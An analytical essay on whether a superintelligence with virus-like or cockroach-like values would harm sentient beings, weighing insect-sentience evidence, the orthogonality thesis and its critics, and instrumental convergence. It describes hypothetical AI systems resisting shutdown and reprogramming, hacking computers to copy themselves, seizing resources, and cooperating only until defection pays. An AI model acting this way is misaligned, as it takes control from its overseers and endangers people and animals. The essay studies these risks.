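# Would a superintelligence with the values of a cockroach or a virus harm sentient life?

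## What the question asks

This thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI) and its dangers imagines a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, with only the wants that people might ascribe to a cockroach or a virus, such as to eat, hide and mate, or to make copies of itself. The question is whether such a mind would harm people, animals and anything else that can feel. The example uses very simple creatures to separate how capable a mind is from what it wants, because engineers might greatly increase a mind's capability without improving its goals.

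### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and invention. It would be better than the best engineers at designing bridges and better than the best lawyers at finding loopholes in contracts. A pocket calculator does not qualify because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, so an agent could be highly intelligent without being kind.

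A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. Filling in a tax return, an example Bostrom uses, is instrumental for nearly everyone, because people do it to stay out of trouble. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, whereas a machine whose only goal was to compute digits of pi might protect itself just so it could keep computing them. Here, "values" means all of an agent's final goals, good or bad.

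An agent is indifferent to something if its final goals give that thing no weight, for or against. For example, a driver on a motorway at night is usually indifferent to the moths that hit the windscreen. She does not swerve to spare them or, as a cruel driver might, to kill them.

A being is sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad to it. A dog that steps on a hot coal presumably feels something bad. A smoke alarm reacts to heat and smoke, but as far as anyone can tell, it feels nothing.

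Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers, or people in general, want it to pursue. A satellite navigation device is slightly misaligned if it finds the shortest route but sends a lorry down a lane too narrow for it. The legend of King Midas illustrates a more serious failure. In the version told in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), Midas got exactly the golden touch he had wished for, and died because the wish ignored his other needs, such as being able to eat.

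### Where an organism's values come from

A virus and a cockroach do not have values in the same sense, and Heylighen's account of where values come from helps explain why. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, and traces them to the fact that organisms can die. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, while a billiard ball rolls wherever a player pushes it and does not come back. On his account, they differ because an organism is a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts, which some biologists call autopoiesis. The network needs a steady flow of food in and waste out, and the organism dies if the flow stops for long. Some conditions therefore help it continue and others threaten it, which Heylighen considers the origin of good and bad.

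Organisms that ignored the difference between what helped and what harmed them left fewer descendants. Those that remain have internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection, and the psychologist Donald Campbell named these mechanisms vicarious selectors. Bitterness, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Even a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. Mechanisms that evolved later respond further in advance, so an animal with a good enough brain avoids a thorn bush on sight, before it gets scratched.

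On this account, an animal is moved by the stand-ins themselves and not by any wish for descendants, so one that likes sweetness will sometimes eat a sweet fruit that kills it. Nothing in the organism adds the selectors up into one score. They act locally and conflict, and which of them prevails depends on the situation. The account is a theory, not an experimental result, but it classifies the cockroach and the virus rather well.

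### What a virus can be said to want

Strictly speaking, a virus values nothing. *What is life?* explains that viruses are not cells and cannot metabolise, grow or reproduce by themselves. They stay inactive until they meet a host cell, but according to *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe*, they are capable of Darwinian evolution. Biologists still dispute whether that makes them alive, but in the survey reported in *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, about four in five people called the viruses of COVID-19 and the common cold living things.

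The thought experiment doesn't require a virus to be alive, so that dispute can stay open here. A virus has no nervous system, and nothing in it represents a goal. It also has no metabolism to maintain, so on Heylighen's account it seems that nothing can go well or badly for it. But the variants that cells copied most are the ones still around, so a biologist can predict a good deal about a virus by treating it as if copying were its aim.

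The thought experiment turns this "as if" into a real goal. A superintelligence with virus-like values would have the single final goal of making as many lasting copies of itself as possible. This change matters because a real virus can only use methods its ancestors acquired through mutation, while a mind with the goal could look for new ones.

### What a cockroach can be said to want

A cockroach has a brain, senses and drives. It approaches food, shelter and mates, and it retreats from heat and predators, roughly as we would expect from Heylighen's account. Here, "cockroach-like values" means a few such drives (food, shelter, safety and mating), each of which the right conditions can satisfy, and no concern for other beings.

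The last part is an idealisation, and slightly unfair to cockroaches. Michigan Public's *These roaches form exclusive long-term relationships after eating each other's wings* (2026) reports that males and females of the wood-feeding species *Salganea taiwanensis* may form lasting pairs. NC State's *German Cockroaches Appear to Be More Social Animals than Previously Thought* (2026) describes how newborn German cockroaches form a kind of social bond with their colony, which they recognise by the smell of its faeces. Neither behaviour amounts to concern for other species.

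A cockroach may also be sentient itself. The difficulty in finding out is that animals can detect and avoid harm without feeling anything, an unconscious process that researchers call nociception. Pain is the unpleasant experience that often goes with it. In 2020 the British government asked the philosopher Jonathan Birch to lead a study of which animals should count as sentient, and his team drew up eight criteria. According to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*, that work led Parliament to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in an Act of 2022. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, list the criteria, which come in substance to these:

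1. The animal has receptors for harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from several senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect those receptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own equivalent chemicals change how it responds to harm.
5. It trades off avoiding harm against gaining a reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it weighs both on a common scale.
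6. It protects or tends the particular place where it is hurt.
7. It learns from harm in ways that go beyond the simplest conditioning.
8. When injured, it seeks out a painkiller.

In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues applied the list to six orders of insects. Adult cockroaches and termites, which belong to one order, met six of the eight criteria, as did adult flies and mosquitoes. The framework classes six as strong evidence for pain. Adult bees, wasps and ants met four. Decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters, had earlier met five criteria, and the British Act covers them.

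Experiments on cockroaches illustrate the evidence behind such a score. In *Nociceptive Pathway in the Cockroach Periplaneta americana*, Emanuel and Libersat (2019) stood tethered cockroaches on oiled glass and held a metal tip against the abdomen. The animals ran for an average of 3.7 seconds when the tip was cold and 15.2 seconds when it was heated. The signal of harmful heat travelled up the nerve cord to the head, and cockroaches without a head responded far less. In *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, the heat signal still reached the brains of cockroaches stung by a jewel wasp, but the animals no longer reacted more strongly to brief heat than to brief touch. Something in the brain therefore helps determine how a cockroach responds to harm, but neither experiment shows that the cockroach finds the harm unpleasant.

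The score of six out of eight may mean less than it seems to. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, so the scores differ only in how many criteria have adequate evidence behind them, and cockroaches and flies are among the insects that laboratories study most. Hardly anyone has tested whether insects seek out painkillers. The effects of these drugs are also ambiguous because, as Crump and colleagues point out, they alter how insects move and learn. The classic evidence against insect pain is also weak. Reports of insects walking normally on injured legs are anecdotal, and human soldiers have done the same. Injured honeybees did not choose morphine more than healthy ones, but insects lack the receptors that morphine acts on.

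Newer studies add a little evidence on whether insects are sentient, but they don't settle the question. In *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research*, Varoni, Dessì and colleagues (2026) report that gabapentin, a drug that dulls responses to harm in vertebrates, altered the escape attempts and hissing of Madagascar cockroaches exposed to heat. They still consider the question of subjective pain unresolved and recommend precaution. According to ScienceAlert, crickets now meet five criteria, after an experiment in which they groomed an antenna that a hot soldering iron had touched. It seems reasonable to treat cockroach sentience as a real possibility.

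Cockroaches may themselves be sentient, which would put them among the potential victims. That would not make a superintelligence with cockroach-like values any safer for others, because a creature can feel its own pain keenly and still give no weight to anyone else's.

### Three readings of the thought experiment

People who put the question may have quite different minds in view, and the answer could depend on which.

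On the copying reading, the superintelligence has virus-like values and nothing else. No number of copies is enough, because one more is always better.

On the drives reading, the superintelligence has a cockroach's drives, such as those for food and safety. A well-fed animal stops eating, and a mind with the same drives might stop too. It is much less clear whether a very capable planner would ever consider itself safe enough to stop seeking more safety.

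On the indifference reading, the superintelligence may want anything, as long as its goals don't include the welfare of others. Sotala and Gloor observe that the older literature on AI risk mostly took the worst case to be human extinction by a superintelligence indifferent to humanity's survival and values. Bostrom's examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

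A copier and a contented cockroach mind are both indifferent to others, so an argument that relies only on indifference applies to all three readings. An argument that relies on an unlimited goal applies to the copier but may not apply to the cockroach mind. I suspect many disagreements about the thought experiment come from switching between these two kinds of argument.

### Why the question is about intelligence

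Real cockroaches do fairly little harm. They can carry disease, and the American cockroach is a pest that can set off allergies. But most cockroaches live far from people and eat decaying matter, and many other animals eat them.

Cockroaches do limited harm partly because they are weak and partly because they stop eating when they are full. A cockroach leaves the bread in a tin alone because it cannot open the tin, not because it has any regard for the owner. A superintelligence with the same values could open any tin, foresee the owner's countermeasures and build whatever it lacked. Whether it did harm would then depend on what it wanted and when it had enough. The mildness of actual cockroaches is therefore no evidence that such a superintelligence would be harmless, although the comparison does not show that it would do harm.

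### Four questions in one

The argument that high intelligence without good values is dangerous conflates four questions, and evidence on one is often little help in answering the others.

Whether a superintelligence could have the values of a cockroach or a virus is mainly a philosophical question. The central claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Heylighen rejects the thesis as a description of real-world intelligence. Observing present AI systems cannot rule such a mind out, because the question concerns all possible minds.

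To ask whether a superintelligence with these values would do harm, we suppose that it exists and consider what it would do. Arguments about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, are directly relevant, and mathematical models make some of them precise. What counts as harm is a question for ethics. Biology provides examples of replicators and clever animals affecting the life around them, but these are analogies, and the most important difference is that none of these replicators or animals is superintelligent.

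The question also depends on how likely such a superintelligence is to arise. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build, though in 2012 he thought that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human-like values. Heylighen, writing after the arrival of language models, thinks that systems which learn from human text also absorb human values, and that they lack the drive for survival that organisms evolved through selection. Evolutionary theory, simulations and the details of how companies train and select their systems all bear on this question.

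One empirical question is whether the values of present AI systems keep up with their capability. The evidence includes experiments on AI models and incidents with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as code and the internet. Good behaviour today would not show that a much more capable successor must behave well. An agent could also cause a bad incident without having anything like a virus's goal.

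Surveys of AI researchers touch on several of these questions at once, though someone can consistently believe that a superintelligence with a virus's values would be a catastrophe and that nobody is ever likely to build one. The surveys measure what informed people believe, which is worth knowing when direct evidence is thin but cannot replace that evidence.

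## Whether great intelligence can go with a virus's or a cockroach's values

According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have the values of a virus or a cockroach. Bostrom, who named the thesis, wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Many people's first response to the thought experiment is that it contradicts itself, because a mind clever enough to outthink every human would surely notice that filling the world with copies of itself is pointless. If the thesis is right, a mind that noticed this would not have to care.

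The "more or less" covers a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. Connecting a goal to the agent's decision-making also takes some processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be unintelligent probably won't stay intelligent for long. Memory and processing power hardly matter here, because a virus's goal and a cockroach's drives are very simple. Self-rewriting might matter a little. A system that aims to copy itself could notice that more copies would fit on the same computers if they were smaller and less intelligent. Whether it would simplify itself depends on what counts as a copy under its goal, and on whether the simpler copies would last without intelligent ones to look after them.

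The thesis also relies on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Some philosophers prefer to reserve the word "intelligent" for minds with sensible goals, which would exclude the copier. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that changing the label would not change what such a machine could build.

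### Possible, easy and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of quite different strength. The weak form is only the claim that at least one possible design for a highly intelligent mind has the goal in question. This can be true even if some designs can't hold some goals. For example, a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl can care only about its own sensory input, not about the number of diamonds in the world.

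Arbital's strong form adds that the mind need not be twisted or inefficient. Pursuing a goal for its own sake would take no more thought than working out how to achieve it. This applies only to goals that somebody could work out how to pursue. No mind, however intelligent, could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, for example.

Neither form implies that such a mind would be easy to build, or that engineers are likely to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online companion, accepts that any training method makes some preferences easier to instil than others.

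Some readers take the orthogonality thesis to make a much bolder claim, that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so you can't infer anything about what a mind wants from how clever it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the thesis's name causes some of the confusion.

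### The argument from payment

The main argument for the thesis starts from something an ordinary person could do.

1. Suppose that rich aliens offer you a million dollars for every paperclip you make.
2. To earn the money you have to answer two questions: how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plan would produce a lot of them.
3. You can answer both without caring about paperclips. You would use what you know of steel, factories and contracts, and you would still remember to eat, because people who starve make no paperclips.
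4. Now imagine a mind that can answer the same questions equally well, but whose answers lead directly to action. It makes paperclips without any payment, because paperclips are what it wants.

The argument also applies to a virus's goal if the aliens pay for lasting copies of a computer program. A competent engineer would soon rent servers and store backups on several continents. We hardly need the aliens for a cockroach's drives, since insect houses pay keepers to give cockroaches food, shelter and safety. A keeper with a doctorate can apply all her knowledge to the job, and a mind that wanted those things for itself could use the same knowledge.

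If Anyone Builds It argues that a very intelligent mind would not drop a simple goal out of boredom. It gives the example of a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person wouldn't leave for more interesting work unless it paid as well. Likewise, a mind that wanted cubes for their own sake would choose its actions by how many cubes they produced, not by how interesting they were.

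Theory also gives the thesis some support. Researchers can write formulas for idealised agents that pursue whatever goal they are given, and the thesis is plainly true of those agents. But the formulas assume more computing power than the agent's whole environment contains, which no real mind will have.

The payment argument also has a weakness. The engineer brings a whole human mind to the work, and perhaps her curiosity, taste and other wants make her good at it. Arbital accepts that the strong form would fail if a mind had to be blind to something to keep wanting paperclips, while a mind paid to make them did not. A critic therefore needs to show either that wanting the odd goal would itself make a mind worse at thinking, or that a mind that thought well enough would stop wanting it.

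### Would it discover right and wrong?

Critics of the thesis often compare moral truths with mathematical ones. They argue that a superintelligence would have to know calculus, even though numbers can't be seen or touched, so it could presumably also discover that suffering is bad. A rational mind that knew this, they say, would stop causing suffering. They also point to humans, who were shaped by evolution to breed but have reasoned their way past some of the instincts it gave them.

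Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses a more empirical argument by the philosopher Peter Railton. Psychopaths show certain cognitive deficits, which Railton takes as evidence that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. He argues that a highly capable system might therefore acquire moral sensitivity by default, and that engineers might not be able to remove it without damaging the rest of the system. He doesn't claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible.

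Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, and that moral reasoning belongs with intelligence. A superintelligence could be the best in the world at working out what it morally ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about doing what is right. If a superintelligence that valued only making copies of itself considered becoming kind, it would choose whichever option led to more copies, and that would usually mean not becoming kind.

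Humans sometimes change their deepest goals, and Dung offers two explanations for why an AI might not. The first is that humans' final goals are really basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. Hunger strikers make that look doubtful. The second is that humans and AI systems are very different, and only humans may be able to change their goals in this way. This seems easier to defend but less informative.

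There is a stricter version of the moral objection, which Dung takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. It needs three assumptions:

- Some moral claims are objectively true (moral realism).
- A sufficiently intelligent mind could know which ones.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right is thereby motivated to do it (a strong form of moral internalism).

If all three hold, it seems a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. Specialists take these views seriously. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably smaller. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that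 moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a copier might be neither.

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and still finds that it doesn't ensure a superintelligence would act morally. A professor of moral philosophy might give faultless ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they do deny that he is making genuine moral judgements. They say that he uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, strong internalism would imply only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement.

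This rules out internalism as a thesis about the meaning of moral words, but not the causal claim that understanding a moral truth would change the goals of any mind. That claim does contradict the orthogonality thesis, though the evidence for it comes from humans, most of whom had some sympathy for others before they did any philosophy.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The usual argument that AI threatens human survival combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think that both premises are true but that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible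 only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching fixed goals. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, just as "banks hold money" and "rivers have banks" don't show that rivers hold money.

Müller and Cannon don't think it helps to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If we choose general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because humans question and revise their goals, and a mind that surpasses them should be able to as well. If we choose instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see the danger. A program that beats everyone at chess has no information about the world beyond the board, and Müller and Cannon ask how it could ever act outside the game. The chess point matters less here, because the thought experiment supposes a mind that excels at nearly everything, but the point about revising goals is a serious objection.

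Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, but argues that it would judge any alternative by its current goal, because that is the only standard it has until it changes its mind. A superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if doing so led to more paperclips, so in most situations it would keep its goal.

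Häggström accepts that an AI built to make paperclips might sometimes change its own goal. A stronger AI could threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker rewrites its goal, and could promise to preserve a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maker would calculate that obeying leaves more paperclips, so it would obey. Even then, all of its reasoning serves its original paperclip goal. Häggström can find no part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he sees no need for a second sense of the word.

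Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. They ask why it could think of killing all humans to improve its chances, but not realize that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answers that it could consider that thought but would reject it as false, because to an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. Greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept a false claim.

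His answer assumes, as he acknowledges, that there is no standard beyond the agent's own goal. He calls the opposing set of claims the Moral Realism Tall Order: objective moral truth exists, any sufficiently intelligent mind can learn it, and a mind that learns it is compelled to act on it. He concedes that most of his reply fails if all three claims are true. He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because he had assumed that stable final goals like the paperclip maker's are possible. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but does not rule it out.

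In a middle case, a mind that keeps revising its goals might settle on one of a limited number of stable ones. Copying seems a fair candidate, since a mind that wanted copies would expect fewer of them if it changed its goal. The cockroach mind is harder to judge because Häggström's argument assumes a single standard against which the mind can measure any change, and a bundle of competing drives may not provide one. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, so this mind would at least have occasion to reflect on its own. Still, resolving a conflict between hunger and fear would give it no obvious reason to care about anyone else.

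### Could such a mind tell what matters?

Heylighen bases his objection to the thesis on what a mind needs in order to think at all, rather than on moral truth. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and over 60 turns that makes roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Life outside chess offers far more options. No computer could examine them all, so any mind needs a way to ignore nearly all of them. This difficulty is called the frame problem.

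Heylighen argues that values solve the problem of deciding what is relevant. They act as filters, so an animal notices dangers and opportunities and ignores the background. Knowledge and values evolved together, and he thinks that separating them would mean losing the intelligence. On his account, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no such filters. If it tried to remove every possible obstacle to its plans, it would have to list hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and so on without end, then find a remedy for each and check how the remedies interfere. Metal beams, for example, keep out termites but may rust.

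Heylighen is surely right that exhaustive search is hopeless. A mind that had one number to increase, and no sense of what affected it, would make no progress. It is much less clear that the filters that narrow the search have to be broad or humane values. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they beat every human without examining every sequence of moves, because they are good at judging which positions look promising. Heylighen accepts that such rules of thumb work within a domain but doubts that they carry over to others, so success at board games answers only part of his objection.

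A single final goal is compatible with many instrumental goals and interests, so a copier could have filters broad enough for the whole world. It would have reason to keep track of electricity prices, gaps in computer security, advances in chemistry and the moods of people who run data centres, because they all affect copying, though it would want none of them for its own sake. Arbital answers a similar worry, that a paperclip maker would fall behind more curious minds because it would study only paperclips. If you can see that some research into electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips later, a mind at least as clever can see it too, and will do the research.

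The objection hardly seems to apply to the cockroach. The selectors that Heylighen describes let it deal with a kitchen floor without being overwhelmed by possibilities, and they include no concern for other species. So values can be rich enough to solve the frame problem and still be entirely selfish. It is unclear whether a few such selectors could guide a mind through law and engineering as well as they guide an insect through a kitchen.

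Heylighen's argument may be a stronger objection to a mind that wants only to copy itself. No mind could calculate how each small choice would affect the number of its copies, so this one would need simpler aims, such as acquiring spare computing power. If it came to want these for their own sake, as animals want sweetness, its single goal would gradually become a set of drives. Its values would then be closer to a cockroach's than a virus's, but would still include no concern for anyone else.

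Heylighen himself warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might favour those that spread the most, and that the result could be a parasite like a computer virus, but more dangerous because it would be intelligent and adaptable. This warning is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that great intelligence can go with a virus's values. His argument is more persuasive as a claim about how such a mind could originate. On that reading, intelligence and virus-like values might evolve together, but nobody could give a finished intellect one crude goal without making it less capable.

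### Values learned from human text

Heylighen's other argument is that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to the language models that companies actually build, because they absorb values together with facts and by the same process. Such a model learns to predict the next words in billions of human documents, and it picks up what the writers took for granted. If a user asks it to complete the phrase "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly choose something like "wrong". If asked for a system that maximises paperclip production, he argues, it will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He also cites studies in which models became better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improved.

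This gives some reason to expect that an AI trained on human writing would start out with values closer to ours than to a virus's. But human writing also includes the speeches of murderers and tyrants, and a good predictor has to be able to continue those as well. The model learns both what people value and what they say when they reject those values, and skill at prediction doesn't by itself determine which will guide its actions. If Anyone Builds It makes a related point about a cube-making superintelligence, which could ace a written exam on ethics while choosing its actions by how many cubes they produce.

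Dung points out that after a model has learned from text, companies also train it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a score that its developers choose. Even large and sophisticated systems can learn to maximise a simple score, such as points in a video game, and some game-playing systems have found ways to collect points by moving in circles forever. In these cases the goal and the skill do seem to vary separately. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to solve a wide range of real-world tasks using any score they chose. If only certain scores would work, broad competence would put some limits on a system's goals.

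Heylighen calls the values a language model absorbs from text "acquired preferences" and says they are less persistent than an animal's inherent values. That may weaken his case, since further training could presumably overwrite such preferences. Experiments can test how much current models act on them.

### From possible to probable

Unless something like the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence with a virus's or a cockroach's values seems possible. Some people try to get from this possibility to a probability by counting possible minds. If a description of a mind takes a million bits, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and at least one of them probably has almost any goal you like. Arbital includes this argument but concedes that it would work equally well for any other property of a mind. Engineers also don't choose minds at random, so we can't infer from the count what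 they will build.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI tend to defend the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible, then proceed as if they had shown that one is likely. The essay lists several ways in which high intelligence and tolerable motives might go together. Nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, and one may not be much harder to make than any other kind. Companies may mostly build limited services instead of agents with sweeping goals. Perhaps a machine can't model social life well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The essay doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and the last is quite speculative, but the orthogonality thesis is not evidence against them.

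The essay also points out that Bostrom's remark about simple goals being easier to build than human-like ones is itself a claim about which motives will accompany intelligence in practice. Not everyone who shares his worries would now agree with it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that current training methods tend to produce complex, weird and unintended preferences. If so, those methods would be unlikely to produce a superintelligence that wanted only copies of itself. They would be much more likely to produce one with strange, tangled goals that gave other beings no weight.

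## How an agent that does not care about others comes to harm them

One argument is that a superintelligence that gives other beings no weight would hurt them in pursuing its goals, even though it has no wish to. A few things, such as energy and freedom from interference, help with almost any goal, and people and animals often need the same things or stand in the way of getting them.

### What helps with almost any goal

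The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* with the example of a chess-playing robot. He predicted that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being switched off, hack other computers to copy itself onto them, and take resources even if doing so hurt others.

The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't win any more games once it is off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) makes the same argument. Bostrom adds that a program with many identical copies might have no reason to prevent the loss of one, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

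The robot would also protect its goal. Like Häggström's paperclip maker, it would judge any change by the goal it has now, so it would resist reprogramming that made it play draughts. There are exceptions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture on the paper, Omohundro mentions that an agent might give itself a real desire for revenge, and let its rivals see it, to deter them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the step from having a goal to protecting it. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it hasn't neglected the means to any goal it has. This may well show that dropping a goal isn't irrational, but it seems to matter less for predicting what the robot would do, because the robot decides whether to allow the reprogramming while it still wants to win at chess.

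The robot has a reason to improve itself, because better thinking would help it in every later game. But Bostrom points out that intelligence also has drawbacks, and an agent may not want more of it than its situation requires. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Resources are useful in the same general way. The robot needs computing power, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would buy it chess books and tutors. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless something counteracts them. A cockroach's drive for food is different because the cockroach wants food for its own sake.

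Bostrom turned the argument into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it converts the Earth into paperclips and then begins converting the rest of the observable universe. The example shows how an agent could harm people without wishing them harm, because they might try to stop it and their bodies contain matter it could use.

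Bostrom also warns against being reassured by a machine's good behaviour. A machine with the goal of computing digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because cooperation lets it compute more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once, even though its goal had not changed.

### A superintelligence with a virus's goal

The copier is a paperclip maximiser that makes copies of itself instead of paperclips. Omohundro's chess robot would also copy itself and spread the copies far apart, but only as insurance against accidents. The copier wants copies for their own sake, so copying is both its final goal and one of the most useful means of achieving it. This leads to harm in four steps.

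1. Every copy needs a processor, memory and electricity. A lasting copy also needs repairs, cooling, and protection from floods, fires and people who would like to delete it.
2. The copier could start with computers that already exist. When it had filled those, it would have to build more, along with the mines, factories and power stations to supply them.
3. It would never have enough, because it values its trillionth copy as much as its second.
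4. Land, water and sunlight that keep animals and people alive could support copies instead. The copier would leave them alone only if taking them would cost it more copies than it gained.

The copier could do great harm just by building on the land that others live on, without ever attacking anyone.

To illustrate how quickly unlimited copying could matter, suppose that the copier begins with one tonne of machinery, which builds another tonne in a month, and that all the new machinery keeps up the same pace. The total would double every month. After 39 months, or three years and three months, it would reach 2<sup>39</sup> tonnes. That is about 550 billion tonnes, roughly the mass of carbon that biologists estimate all living things contain. A year earlier the machinery would weigh about 134 million tonnes, or roughly 0.02% of the final amount, so people who judged the danger by the machinery's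 size might notice it late.

The monthly doubling is invented. If each doubling took a year, the same growth would take 39 years. The doubling also couldn't continue for ever, because factories would run short of power and parts, and the speed of light would eventually stop even an expansion into space from doubling at a steady rate. The comparison with living things is only of mass. Silicon and iron would probably be more useful to a copier than flesh, and rock contains far more of both, so animals would be in more danger from losing their habitat than from being used as raw material.

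### A superintelligence with a cockroach's drives

It is harder to argue that a superintelligence with a cockroach's values would cause widespread harm, because it can have enough food and shelter. A power station and a solid building might meet those needs, so the argument has to rest on its desire for safety, and in particular on its efforts to protect itself against future threats.

A good planner would see that its present comforts might not last. Its operators could switch it off, a war could cut the power, and over a long enough period an asteroid could hit the building. The agent could store fuel, keep backups in other places and defend them, and each step would reduce the risk a little.

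Bostrom argues that this sort of caution need not end. He imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could test whether they meet the specification, test again in case the first test was faulty, and acquire more resources for further tests. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop. An agent that cared only about its home planet could likewise harvest distant parts of the universe to build stronger defences. With self-copying spacecraft this would take little effort, so even a tiny gain in safety might justify it. A cockroach mind that reasoned like this would keep expanding long after it was comfortable, and would treat people as a hazard to remove.

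But the 32-paperclip agent goes on testing because Bostrom assumes that it maximises expected utility, meaning it always picks the action with the best average result by its own standard, however small the gain. A real cockroach runs when it senses danger and rests when the danger seems to have gone, rather than maximising its safety. A superintelligence with a similar drive would want to be free of signs of danger, and might be content whenever there were none. It is unclear how stable this contentment would be, because a mind that can predict a threat 50 years ahead might take the prediction itself as a sign of danger.

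Bostrom's example also assumes that the agent can get the extra resources without giving up or risking anything it cares about. But fighting people for them would be risky. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the cockroach mind over the next century if it stays quiet, and a 1 in 100 chance if it attacks them. Staying quiet is then safer. A stronger mind would run less risk in a war, but it would also have less to fear from people in peacetime, so greater strength doesn't obviously make an attack more attractive. It might also protect itself in ways that hurt hardly anyone, such as burying its backups.

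The drive to mate might be more worrying. Each animal's wish to mate can be satisfied, but its offspring will want to mate too, so a population can grow even though none of its members wants it to. If mating produced new superintelligences, their combined demand for power and shelter could come to closely resemble the copier's.

The argument gives good reason to expect the cockroach mind to harm anyone who seriously threatened it. The case that it would also harm everyone else is much weaker than it is for the copier, and depends on whether its desire for safety has a limit.

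### From useful to catastrophic

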